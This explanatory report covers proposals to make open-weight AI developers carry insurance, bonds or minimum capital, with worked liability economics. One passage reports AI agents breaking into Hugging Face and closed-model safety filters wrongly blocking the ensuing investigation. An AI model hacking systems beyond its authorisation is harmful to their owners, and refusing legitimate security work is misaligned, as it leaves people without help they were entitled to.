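# Compulsory Insurance and Financial Guarantees for Developers of Open-Weight AI Models

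## What the requirement is and why it has been proposed

Compulsory insurance for developers of open-weight AI models is a proposed legal requirement. Before publishing a highly capable model, a company would have to prove that money exists to pay for the harm the model might do. The proof could be an insurance policy, a bond from a third party or a minimum amount of the company's own capital. These are all forms of financial assurance. Supporters want victims to be compensated even when the damage exceeds the developer's total worth, and they want the developer to face the cost of a risky release while it can still withhold the model. As of December 2026, the requirement appears to exist only as a proposal.

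### What a developer gives up when it publishes weights

A model's weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that are adjusted during training and store what the model has learned. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, copy and change them and run the model on their own machine. Open source means that the code is published, and some models are both open-weight and open source. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper, saying that some companies control every interaction you have with it while others let you take it home and do what you want with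 it.

Developers do much of their work against misuse while people are using the model. Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, found that some users had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Each of these steps depends on requests passing through the company's own systems.

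A developer loses this control once it publishes a model's weights. When someone runs a copy on their own hardware, the developer cannot monitor its use or close an account, and deleting the original file does not remove existing copies. Users can also decline a safety update and keep the old version. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in guidance summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, wrote that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable", and that new weights may arrive well after the threat they are meant to address. Users can also remove the safeguards built into the model itself. The developer therefore has to do most of what it can about the risk before release, which is why the proposals apply their condition at that point.

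According to the same guidance, openness alone does not determine how risky a system is, because the model, its use and the controls around it all matter. Publication also has benefits. When AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, the safety filters on closed models misclassified the company's investigation as an attack and blocked it, and Hugging Face used open-weight models to help with the work. That same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter that accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. A duty to insure is a middle position between the two sides, at least in form, because it lets developers publish if someone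 with enough money agrees to cover the risk.

### Liability, and what happens when the money runs out

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from the office of Senator Josh Hawley, gives the example of a defective toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can then sue the maker. The lawsuit can compensate the family, and the risk of being sued gives the maker a reason to check the toy before selling it.

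Both effects depend on the maker having the money. Suppose a company owns $10 million in assets and its product causes $100 million of damage. A court can award the full sum, but the victims will collect $10 million at most. A company that foresees this has no more financial reason to prevent a $100 million accident than a $10 million one. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that the largest harms AI systems might cause far exceed what AI companies would be worth in liquidation, and that a judgment above that value adds no deterrence.

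Lawmakers have long dealt with this problem in other trades by requiring proof of funds in advance. Nearly every US state requires car owners to carry insurance for the harm they do to others. Contractors often need a surety bond, in which a third party promises to pay if, for instance, a builder hired to repair a school abandons the job. The third party can then reclaim the money from the builder, which is the main way a bond differs from insurance. Banks face a minimum capital requirement, which makes them fund part of their lending with their owners' money so that losses on bad loans fall on the owners before they reach depositors.

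The premium is the price of an insurance policy. The deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything, and the policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose a company pays a premium of $20,000 a year for a policy with a $50,000 deductible and a $5 million limit, and a court then orders it to pay $8 million. The company pays the first $50,000, the insurer pays the next $5 million, and the company must pay the remaining $2.95 million itself. If it cannot, the victims do not receive that part of the money. A law that required insurance but set no minimum limit would therefore achieve little.

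The deductible is meant to limit moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A policyholder who must cover part of every loss still has some reason to prevent it. The insurer can also protect itself through underwriting, its assessment of the risk before it agrees to a price and terms. Much of the hope for compulsory AI insurance rests on underwriting, because it would have a party with its own money at stake judge how dangerous a model is.

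Liability insurance pays damages only when the policyholder is legally liable for them, so requiring developers to insure compensates victims only where the law makes developers liable. If someone downloads a model, alters it and does harm with the altered version, and the law holds only that person responsible, neither the developer nor its insurer owes the victims anything.

### The proposal of 2023

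The proposal to tie insurance to the release of weights goes back at least to 2023, and it began with this gap in liability. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) was written by biosecurity researchers, several of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who feared that later models would help a malicious person start a pandemic. They thought a developer could keep a closed model reasonably safe through monitoring and updates, but not a model whose weights were public.

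Gopal and colleagues then considered who would pay. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and the draft contained language that should have made whoever releases a model liable for foreseeable harms. Some governments wanted an exemption for open-source models, and some policy analysts objected that developers cannot realistically monitor misuse after release. Gopal and colleagues argued that the original developer would probably escape liability even without an exemption, because it would fall on whoever had altered the model and published the altered version. That person would be unlikely to be found and even less likely to have the money.

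They proposed a milder version of the rule for nuclear power, under which a plant's owner is liable for the damage it causes regardless of fault. A developer that publishes weights, or fails to keep them secure, would be liable for damage above a set threshold, no matter who caused it. Lawmakers would define the threshold, perhaps as some fraction of the deaths or economic losses of COVID-19. The developer would be liable only for foreseeable catastrophes, with evidence that the risk was known, but an indirect contribution would be enough. Lawmakers could cap the total liability, as they did for nuclear operators in the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US statute on nuclear accidents. The developer's general liability insurance would have to cover such damage, and a developer without insurance would face severe criminal penalties.

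The scheme relies mainly on the insurance premium to influence developers. Gopal and colleagues wanted the premium to depend, at least at first, on the model's biological capability, so that a model with no feasible path to catastrophe would add nothing to the cost and a dangerous one would be expensive to release. When other routes to catastrophe became foreseeable, premiums for models capable of them would rise without new legislation. The law would not need to prescribe tests either, because insurers charge more when they are unsure of the risk, which gives developers a reason to hire the best outside evaluators they can find. The scheme would move the cost of a possible disaster from taxpayers to the people who chose to take the risk.

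Parts of the scheme work against each other. Liability requires evidence that the risk was known, which could give developers a reason not to look for risks. Premiums could counter this, because an insurer will charge more for an untested model, but only if it expects to pay when things go wrong. The threshold is also very high. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion; a hundredth of that is $160 billion, and it is doubtful that insurers could cover such a sum. The 2023 proposal allows a cap but suggests no figure. It also covers leaked or stolen weights, so closed developers would need insurance too, and would need it before any theft, though the proposal's summary does not say so.

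By 2026 the argument had widened from pandemics to who should check AI developers. Many US proposals rely on independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that the state licenses and that developers typically choose and pay. Weil objected that an auditor who depends on repeat business from the companies it clears will be lenient. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the resulting claims. He therefore proposed that the government set a minimum amount of cover, check that insurers are solvent, and let the insurers judge the models. His policies would run year by year and cover the developer as a whole, and a developer that moved from closed access to an open-weight release would have to be underwritten again.

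Weil also explained that insurance has to be compulsory because a company has little reason to buy it for losses it could never be made to pay. Without a requirement, developers will insure against small harms and leave large ones uninsured. He conceded that no private pool of capital could cover a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19, and aimed the requirement at the "insurable layer", the harms that insurers can pay for. This is much narrower than what Gopal and colleagues had in mind, but probably more workable.

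Weil said that if a developer has to change course because it cannot afford the premium, the system is working. This holds if the premium reflects the risk, but not if insurers decline to quote at all, because the requirement then bans harmless and dangerous releases alike. The title of Allen (2026), *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, suggests that this concern is realistic.

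### The law in December 2026

As of December 2026, no US or EU law appears to make insurance, a bond or minimum capital a condition of publishing model weights. This is fairly certain for US federal law. Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law in mid-October, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the largest developers, was still being rewritten in November.

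Most of the federal proposals either make developers submit to checks or make them easier to sue. The FRONTIER Act does the first. Its forerunner, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would have required large developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and undergo outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Anthropic's own draft bill asks for testing, public reports and regular review by outside evaluators. It would also let the government ask a judge to halt a model that threatens to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), which summarizes the draft, mentions no duty to insure against damage on that scale.

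Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October that comes closest in form to a condition on release. Developers could not release the models it covers until an independent audit confirmed that the models met federal standards, and open-source models would get specialised standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The framework also proposes legal accountability for foreseeable harms, as IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* reported. The condition is an audit, however, and MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* does not list insurance or a bond among the framework's six areas.

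On the same day, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a draft House bill, the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) also presents it as a liability measure. A Senate bill from the same month, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would make developers liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking by AI agents whose abilities they knew or should have known about (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Measures like these would increase what a developer might owe, but they would not help a victim recover the part of an award that the developer cannot pay.

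The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law, but Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for damage by AI agents and no settled answer on how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user who instructs the model. That division matters most for open weights, and it can only be harder to settle when a third party may have altered the model before it reached the user.

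State law has also moved toward auditors. In spring 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a developer in court but not fully shield it. California's SB 813, as Weil describes it, offered developers a shield from liability if they met a private body's standards, which is nearly the opposite of requiring them to carry insurance. No insurance condition has been found in the other states or the EU, but this conclusion is less certain than the federal one because it covers so many legislatures.

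The position could change in 2027. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Weil argued in July that amending the FRONTIER Act would be enough to bring in insurance, because the bill already provides for licensed verifiers and federal oversight. The changes Trahan was reported to be making in November cover state pre-emption, incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors, but not insurance.

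## Testing whether a developer could pay for the harm

Requiring developers to prove they can pay for harm is useful only where they otherwise couldn't. To identify those cases, a lawmaker has to compare the harm a release could cause with what a court could collect from the company that published the weights. Any shortfall also affects how much the company gains by being careful, which economists worked out in the 1980s.

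### A worked example

The standard analysis is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which considers a party that can make an accident less likely by taking care. If the party spends x on care, an accident happens with probability p(x) and causes harm L. Society does best when the party chooses the x that minimizes x + p(x)L. But a party with assets of y, where y is less than L, can lose at most y. If it is indifferent to risk, it minimizes x + p(x)y instead, and so takes too little care. Shavell's example is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because the utility has only a hundred million dollars to lose.

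Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $20 million. For $5 million, the developer could take a precaution, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, that would cut the chance to 0.25% and the expected harm to $5 million. The precaution is worthwhile because it avoids $15 million of expected harm. But a developer with $100 million in assets can lose at most $100 million, so the precaution lowers its expected payment only from $1 million to $0.25 million. Because the developer would spend $5 million to save $0.75 million, it does not take the precaution.

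| Developer's assets | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving | Worth $5 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $0.25 million | $0.75 million | No |
| $600 million | $6 million | $1.5 million | $4.5 million | No |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $2.5 million | $7.5 million | Yes |
| $2 billion or more | $20 million | $5 million | $15 million | Yes |

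The developer takes the precaution once its assets exceed about $667 million, a third of the possible harm. A company that can't pay for all the harm can therefore still have enough at stake to take some precautions. The developer with $1 billion takes this one but would refuse an equally effective one costing $10 million because of its price, even though that one would also be worth its cost to society.

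The developer's limited assets also distort its decision whether to publish. Even with the precaution, the release costs society $10 million on average: $5 million for the precaution and $5 million for the remaining expected harm. It should go ahead only if the benefits exceed that. The developer with $100 million skips the precaution and expects to lose $1 million, so it will publish for any gain above that. Shavell counted only the benefit to the party carrying on the activity, but much of the benefit of a free model goes to people who pay the developer nothing. A developer that had to pay for all of the harm but received little of the benefit might withhold a release that would benefit society overall.

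The figures in the table are for strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care, so it has a stronger reason to be careful. The developer with $600 million expects to lose $6 million if it skips the precaution and nothing if it takes it, so it spends the $5 million. The asset level at which the precaution becomes worthwhile falls from about $667 million to $500 million. Shavell showed that this level is generally lower under negligence, but victims then bear the harm that careful developers still cause.

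The negligence rule also works only if a court would recognise the precaution as part of proper care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that negligence is the only route to liability now clearly open against US developers, and that a plaintiff must prove that a well-established precaution would have prevented the injury. A new or unusual safeguard would not qualify, so a developer that skipped one would owe nothing, whatever its assets or insurance.

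The same arithmetic supports Weil's point that developers will not insure against large losses unless required to. A fair premium for $2 billion of cover, with no profit for the insurer, would be $20 million, of which $19 million would cover losses the developer could not have paid itself. Shavell found that a party indifferent to risk buys no cover in this position, and that one that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets exceed some critical level.

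### When precautions cost money

Shavell treated care as effort, which does not reduce the assets available to victims, but a developer usually has to spend cash on it. Beard's *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) showed that this can reverse the conclusion: a company that might go bankrupt may take too little care or too much, and a richer company is not necessarily more careful. If an accident bankrupts the company anyway, the victims have in effect paid for its precautions, because the cash spent on them would otherwise have gone to the victims.

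The size of this subsidy depends on how likely an accident remains after the precaution. For the developer with $100 million, that chance is 0.25%, so the victims' share of the $5 million is $12,500, which is too little to change the decision. If the chance were still 40%, their share would be $2 million and might well change it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) quotes a passage in which Shavell himself later made this point. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, adds that the subsidy applies only to spending that makes an accident less likely, not to spending that makes it smaller. Beard's objection is correct, but it makes almost no difference for the rare disasters that worry supporters of compulsory cover.

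Even a developer rich enough to pay for the harm may avoid liability if plaintiffs cannot connect the harm to its model. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that economists had long grouped defendants who cannot pay with defendants who are never caught, and propose treating them separately. With open weights, as Gopal and colleagues warned, the person who altered the model may never be found. The developer is easy to find, but the plaintiff has to trace the harm to its model, perhaps through several altered copies. Suppose plaintiffs would succeed in one case out of four. For a developer able to pay the whole $2 billion, the $5 million precaution would then reduce expected liability by only $3.75 million, so the developer would skip it. More assets or insurance would not help, because neither the developer nor its insurer would have to pay in the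 other three cases.

### Evidence that companies shelter from liability

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River. In 1975 the Environmental Protection Agency decided that Life Sciences' plant had to be dismantled and fined the company $3.8 million. Life Sciences never paid, because by then it was worth $32. Alberini and Austin (1999) describe the case in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of whether such cases are common.

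Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tried to determine whether companies across the US economy were avoiding liability by moving dangerous work into small firms. They focused on hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which cause disease long after exposure and lead to large damages. The size of the damages gives a company a reason to avoid them, and the delay gives it time to hand the dangerous stage of production to a separate small company that will have nothing left when the claims arrive. Ringleb and Wiggins ran regressions on the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, a period in which the liability rules changed. They linked the change of the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and concluded that this kind of divestiture might be a significant problem.

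The design is weak because counting new firms does not show why people founded them. Other things that affect small firms in dangerous trades changed in the same years, including federal regulation of workplace safety. Alberini and Austin had a better comparison, because some US states hold polluters strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites while others require proof of negligence. The number with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995, and they compared reports of chemical spills across states and years. They found that strict liability made spills less serious, but only after they allowed for states with serious spills being more likely to adopt it. They also found signs that larger firms were leaving risky processes to smaller ones, and thought the practice was widespread.

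A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* reports more cautiously that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but have not necessarily grown in number. Ringleb and Wiggins had treated the arrival of new firms as evidence that risk was being shifted, so this finding undercuts their measure, though not the idea that risk collects in companies with little to lose.

The clearest evidence of cause and effect comes from a court ruling. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Only some federal appeals courts had been tougher on parents before then, so the ruling changed the law in only part of the country. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared subsidiaries in the places where the law changed with those elsewhere. Where parents gained protection,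 toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%. They found no sign that production had changed, but the subsidiaries had invested less in controlling pollution. The increase came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that, in a *Strategic Management Journal* study of chemical companies, each extra layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. That figure is harder to interpret, since a company may add layers because its business pollutes heavily.

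All of this evidence concerns pollution, which happens often enough for regulators and companies to learn from it. A catastrophe from a published model would be rare, and there is less evidence on how companies prepare for rare events. Still, Life Sciences needed a factory to take over the Kepone business, whereas publishing a model takes little more than uploading a file. A large developer could train a model and let an affiliate with almost no money release it. None of these studies covers AI developers, so they can't show whether any would do this. But they give a regulator reason to check the assets of the company that publishes the weights, not just those of its corporate group.

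### Trout's $20 billion test

Trout asked which AI developers are judgment-proof. He started from what insurers can cover, to avoid guessing how much harm the developers' models might do. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to be in the low billions of dollars. Some companies combine several policies, but he found no total above $20 billion. He therefore asked whether each developer could pay a sudden $20 billion liability. If it could, requiring it to carry as much insurance as the market can sell would add little to what victims receive.

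Trout used figures from mid-2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft passed easily, each with net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. They still do, since $20 billion is less than 3% of their combined planned capital spending for this year (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Nvidia, which publishes weights but was not on Trout's list, also passes. It took in $96.2 billion in the three months to July 2026 (Fortune, 2026, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*), so $20 billion is about three weeks of its sales.

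OpenAI, which has published weights for some of its models, was a harder case. In mid-2025 investors valued it at $300 billion, but it had earned only $3.7 billion in revenue the year before and had reportedly lost about $5 billion. Trout thought it would lack the cash to pay but might be able to raise it. By August 2026 its revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year (The Business Times, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). A month later it was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*). It would probably pass the test now. But its revenue is not all available to pay for harm, and investors may be less willing to fund it just after a disaster. Trout described how a rush to sell shares and collect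 collateral could force the company into bankruptcy.

Anthropic's revenue has grown even faster, from about $2 billion a year in Trout's figures to a run rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters (2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). It keeps its weights closed, so it would need cover only under a law that also applied to stolen weights. Trout also judged xAI fairly safe, partly because Elon Musk's fortune stood behind it. That judgment is generous, because shareholders do not ordinarily have to pay a company's debts, and Musk's money would reach victims only if he chose to contribute it or had signed a guarantee.

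### Smaller and foreign developers

The position of the smaller companies seems to have changed little since Trout wrote. Mistral, the French start-up, then had annualised revenue of about $30 million and a valuation of about $6 billion, and he expected a $20 billion liability to bankrupt companies like it. Even the $2 billion in the worked example would probably be too much. A company's valuation is a poor guide to what a court could collect, because it reflects the earnings investors hope for rather than what the company owns. Trout noted that a start-up's assets are mostly algorithms, reputation and staff, that buyers pay little for these in a bankruptcy, and that the staff can leave. A developer of open-weight models is in a worse position because anyone can already download its main product for free.

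Chinese companies publish many of the best-known open-weight models, and outsiders know less about their finances. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot, a venture-funded start-up, appear to publish no accounts, so a regulator would have to demand them to apply the test. Xiaomi is a listed maker of phones and electric cars with annual revenue in the tens of billions of dollars. It could probably pay $2 billion but might not be able to pay $20 billion.

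Even if these developers have the money, a US court may not be able to make them pay. Weil warns that a judgment against a foreign developer may be hard to enforce if the developer has few assets in the country where people were hurt, as already happens with many cyberattacks. Xiaomi does little business in the United States, so an American victim might recover little more from it than from a bankrupt company.

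Non-profit and university laboratories get most of their funding from grants and donations, and a non-profit institute could not pay $2 billion. Some universities have larger endowments, but donors often restrict how the money can be used. State universities may also be able to claim sovereign immunity, the rule that generally shields governments from lawsuits. Weil doubts that liability does much to deter public bodies anyway, because officials respond more to politics than to money. These laboratories generally train smaller models than companies do, so fewer of their releases are likely to be capable of causing $2 billion in harm. If one did cause that much harm, the victims would bear almost all of the loss.

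### Who has the gap, and who can afford to close it

In earlier work Trout, like Weil, had treated inability to pay as the main problem with AI developers' incentives. After running the test he concluded, to his surprise, that it was not, because $20 billion is a modest sum for most of the leading companies. He thought Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if a rule required OpenAI and xAI to keep $20 billion, or $80 billion, in cash. In his view, overconfidence and the race for market share mattered more. He also criticised the basic theory for ignoring future profits, which a company loses in bankruptcy along with its present assets.

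This is a fair criticism of the worked example, since a developer with $100 million in the bank and excellent prospects has more than $100 million to lose. But the $20 billion in Trout's test is the limit of what insurers sell, and the harm could be larger. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that no single AI company could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe, and uses Hurricane Katrina, which cost $125 billion, and COVID-19 as yardsticks. COVID-19 is the more convincing example, because the richest technology companies might survive a bill the size of Katrina's but none could pay for a pandemic.

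Compulsory insurance would therefore achieve little with Meta or Nvidia. They can pay for harm below $20 billion themselves, and above that there is probably no cover to buy, which is a problem of insurance supply. Trout's question about Altman and Musk also concerns companies that can raise billions. The answer may be different for a start-up with $100 million. Without insurance, its victims would not be fully compensated for a larger loss, whether or not insurance would make the start-up more careful. Compulsory insurance could cover the rest, which is $1.9 billion of the $2 billion in the worked example.

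But the start-up also has to pay the premium, and $20 million would take a fifth of its assets before the insurer added anything for expenses, profit or uncertainty. Nvidia takes in that much revenue in about half an hour. If the start-up took the $5 million precaution and the insurer could verify it, the fair premium would fall to $5 million, for a total cost of $10 million, still a tenth of the start-up's assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can keep parties with few assets out of activities they should be allowed to carry on.

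Some of those exclusions would be correct, since a start-up that cannot raise $10 million for a release that costs society $10 million on average should perhaps not make the release. Others would be mistakes, most likely the exclusions of non-profit laboratories, which may do far more than $10 million of good with a model and collect none of it. Lawmakers could exempt these laboratories, but some of them are among the developers least able to pay. The form of the requirement also matters, because a developer that could afford a $5 million premium might never be able to show that it has $2 billion of its own.

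## Choosing between insurance, bonds and minimum capital

A start-up with $100 million can promise victims $2 billion only if someone else guarantees most of it. Regulators in other industries accept several kinds of guarantee. Florida's hazardous-waste law, quoted in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019), allows cash, a trust fund, a surety bond, a letter of credit, insurance, a financial test, a corporate guarantee or a combination of them. These differ in who loses money when harm occurs, and therefore in who has a reason to prevent it.

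### Who loses money

Under liability insurance, the insurer pays most of the loss up to the policy limit, so the developer's incentive to be careful depends largely on whether its premium changes with its conduct.

Under a surety bond, a developer rich enough to repay the surety bears the full loss, so it keeps its full incentive to take care, and the fee can be low. If the developer can't repay, the surety is in practice an insurer. On a $2 billion bond the start-up could repay less than $100 million, so a fair fee would be about $19 million, close to the $20 million for insurance. Sureties also prefer to guarantee a definite task whose cost they can estimate, such as finishing a building, and nobody can estimate the damage from a published model in that way. A letter of credit works much like a bond, with a bank in the surety's place.

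Cash in trust is the developer's own money, held by a trustee for victims. It remains available if the business fails, but the developer can't use it for anything else, and no outsider with money at stake examines the model. A minimum capital requirement is less restrictive because the developer can keep using the assets, and its shareholders lose money if it has to pay a claim. However, the assets may shrink before a claim arrives, and in a bankruptcy victims may have to share them with lenders and suppliers.

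A parent guarantee is a company's promise to pay for its subsidiary. It addresses the problem of developers that publish through a subsidiary with almost no money. Shavell argued that a parent held liable by law will insist on precautions by its subsidiary if it can observe them, and a similar argument applies to guarantees. A guarantee costs little to give, but victims can collect only what the parent is able to pay when they claim.

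### The $2 billion example with each instrument

With no requirement, the start-up skips the precaution. The precaution would cost $5 million and cut the chance of a $2 billion disaster from 1% to 0.25%, but it would reduce the start-up's own expected loss by only $0.75 million.

Now suppose the law requires $2 billion of insurance, and the insurer charges a fair premium and can verify whether the start-up has taken the precaution. The premium is $20 million without the precaution and $5 million with it, so the start-up spends $5 million on the precaution to save $15 million in premiums.

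A lower limit can fall just short of making the precaution worthwhile. With $500 million of cover, the precaution cuts the premium from $5 million to $1.25 million, saving $3.75 million. It also protects the start-up's own assets, which are still at risk above the limit, and that is worth the same $0.75 million as before. The total benefit of $4.5 million is less than the precaution costs, so the start-up skips it. The limit has to reach about $567 million for the precaution to be worthwhile. Below that, raising the limit gives victims more money but doesn't lead this developer to publish a safer model.

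If the insurer can't tell whether the developer took the precaution, it has to charge the same premium either way. With full cover, the start-up then pays $20 million in advance and nothing after a disaster, so the precaution saves it nothing. Partial cover is only slightly better. A start-up that has paid $5 million for a $500 million policy has $95 million left to lose, and its saving from the precaution falls from $0.75 million to about $0.71 million. Paying the premium reduces what the policyholder has at stake, an effect Shavell called premium-related moral hazard. A deductible would have to be about $667 million to make the precaution worthwhile, and the start-up could never pay that.

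A capital requirement of $700 million does solve the problem, and no outsider has to observe anything. With $700 million to lose, the developer takes the precaution because it reduces its expected loss by $5.25 million. But the start-up must first persuade investors to risk another $600 million, and if the disaster happens anyway, $1.3 billion of the harm would go uncompensated.

| What the law requires of the start-up | Can the insurer or surety verify the precaution? | What the precaution saves | Worth $5 million? |
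|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not applicable | $0.75 million | No |
| $2 billion of insurance | Yes | $15 million | Yes |
| $500 million of insurance | Yes | $4.5 million | No |
| $2 billion of insurance | No | Nothing | No |
| $2 billion surety bond | Yes | $15 million | Yes |
| $2 billion surety bond | No | About $0.6 million | No |
| $700 million of capital | Not applicable | $5.25 million | Yes |

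Insurance is better for victims than capital, but by less than one would expect from the policy limits. Shavell cites a 2002 study of the US courts in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid, and much of the rest went to lawyers. He concluded that the best argument for these requirements was their effect on behaviour.

### Insurance against a capital floor

In 2005 Shavell compared a rule that bars anyone whose assets fall below a floor with one that lets them buy insurance for the shortfall. If insurers can see how careful each person is, the best insurance rule always does better than the best capital floor. The worked example shows why. Under a capital floor of $50 million, a developer with $60 million could publish and would skip the precaution. Under compulsory cover of $2 billion, the same developer would take the precaution. So would a developer with $10 million, which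 the floor would have excluded but which could just afford the $5 million precaution and the $5 million premium.

When insurers can't observe how careful their customers are, either minimum capital or compulsory insurance can work better. One of Shavell's examples favours minimum capital. An accident would cost 100, and a precaution costing 2.49 cuts its chance from 15% to 10%. Half the people own 20 and half own 50. The precaution saves someone with 50 to lose an average of 2.50, slightly more than it costs, so a minimum of 50 admits only careful people. Suppose the state allows insurance instead. If it requires assets plus cover of less than about 87, some of the people with 20 buy cover and take part without taking the precaution. If it requires more, they drop out, but the people with 50 must also buy cover. The premium leaves them with about 46, so the precaution is worth only 2.32 to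 them and they stop taking it.

Insurance does better than a capital floor when the important decision is whether to take part in an activity. In another of Shavell's examples, the chance of harm is 10% however careful people are, and the activity costs society 10 on average. A third of the people gain 15 from it and the rest gain 5. Full insurance costs 10, so only those who gain 15 go ahead. A capital floor must be 50 to deter those who gain 5, but it also excludes everyone with assets between 10 and 50 who would have gained 15.

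An insurer may struggle to judge a developer's precautions, but it can easily find out whether the developer has published a model's weights. If the start-up has to pay $20 million for $2 billion of cover, it will publish only if it expects to gain more than $20 million, whereas without the requirement it would publish for any gain above $1 million. Even if insurers couldn't judge precautions, compulsory insurance would therefore discourage releases that do more harm than good, but it wouldn't make the remaining releases safer.

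Shavell also found that the best level of required coverage may be less than the full harm, because some people can't afford the premium for an activity that is worth its risks. Companies are less likely to have this problem because they can borrow against future profits, but a laboratory that gives its models away has no such profits.

His analysis assumes that care makes an accident less likely. Kim and Koh studied care that reduces the damage instead. Suppose the chance of a disaster stays at 1%, but the $5 million precaution cuts the damage from $2 billion to $500 million, perhaps because the developer leaves the most dangerous material out of the training data. The precaution still saves society $15 million in expected damage. A developer with $500 million could pay for all of the reduced damage, but it has no reason to take the precaution because it would lose everything in a disaster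 either way. A developer with $800 million expects to lose $8 million without the precaution and $10 million with it, including the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth its cost only to a developer with at least $1 billion, twice the damage that a careful developer would cause.

Kim and Koh showed that the best minimum capital requirement can be higher than the harm a careful party would cause, whereas Shavell had concluded that it is always lower than the harm. Kim and Koh also showed that the best policy is sometimes to exclude everyone who can't pay in full. A lawmaker who sets the requirement by estimating the harm a well-made model might cause could therefore set it much too low.

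They still ranked a rule that accepts insurance at least as high as a pure capital floor, as Shavell did for cases where insurers can observe how much care the policyholder takes. But their result is weak support for ordinary liability insurance because it depends on an unusual kind of policy. In their model, the insurer pays a fixed sum whenever an accident happens, so a policyholder who keeps the damage small keeps the difference. Real liability insurance pays only the damages owed, so a fully insured developer would gain nothing by limiting them unless the insurer lowered the premium.

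### Bonds for oil wells in Texas

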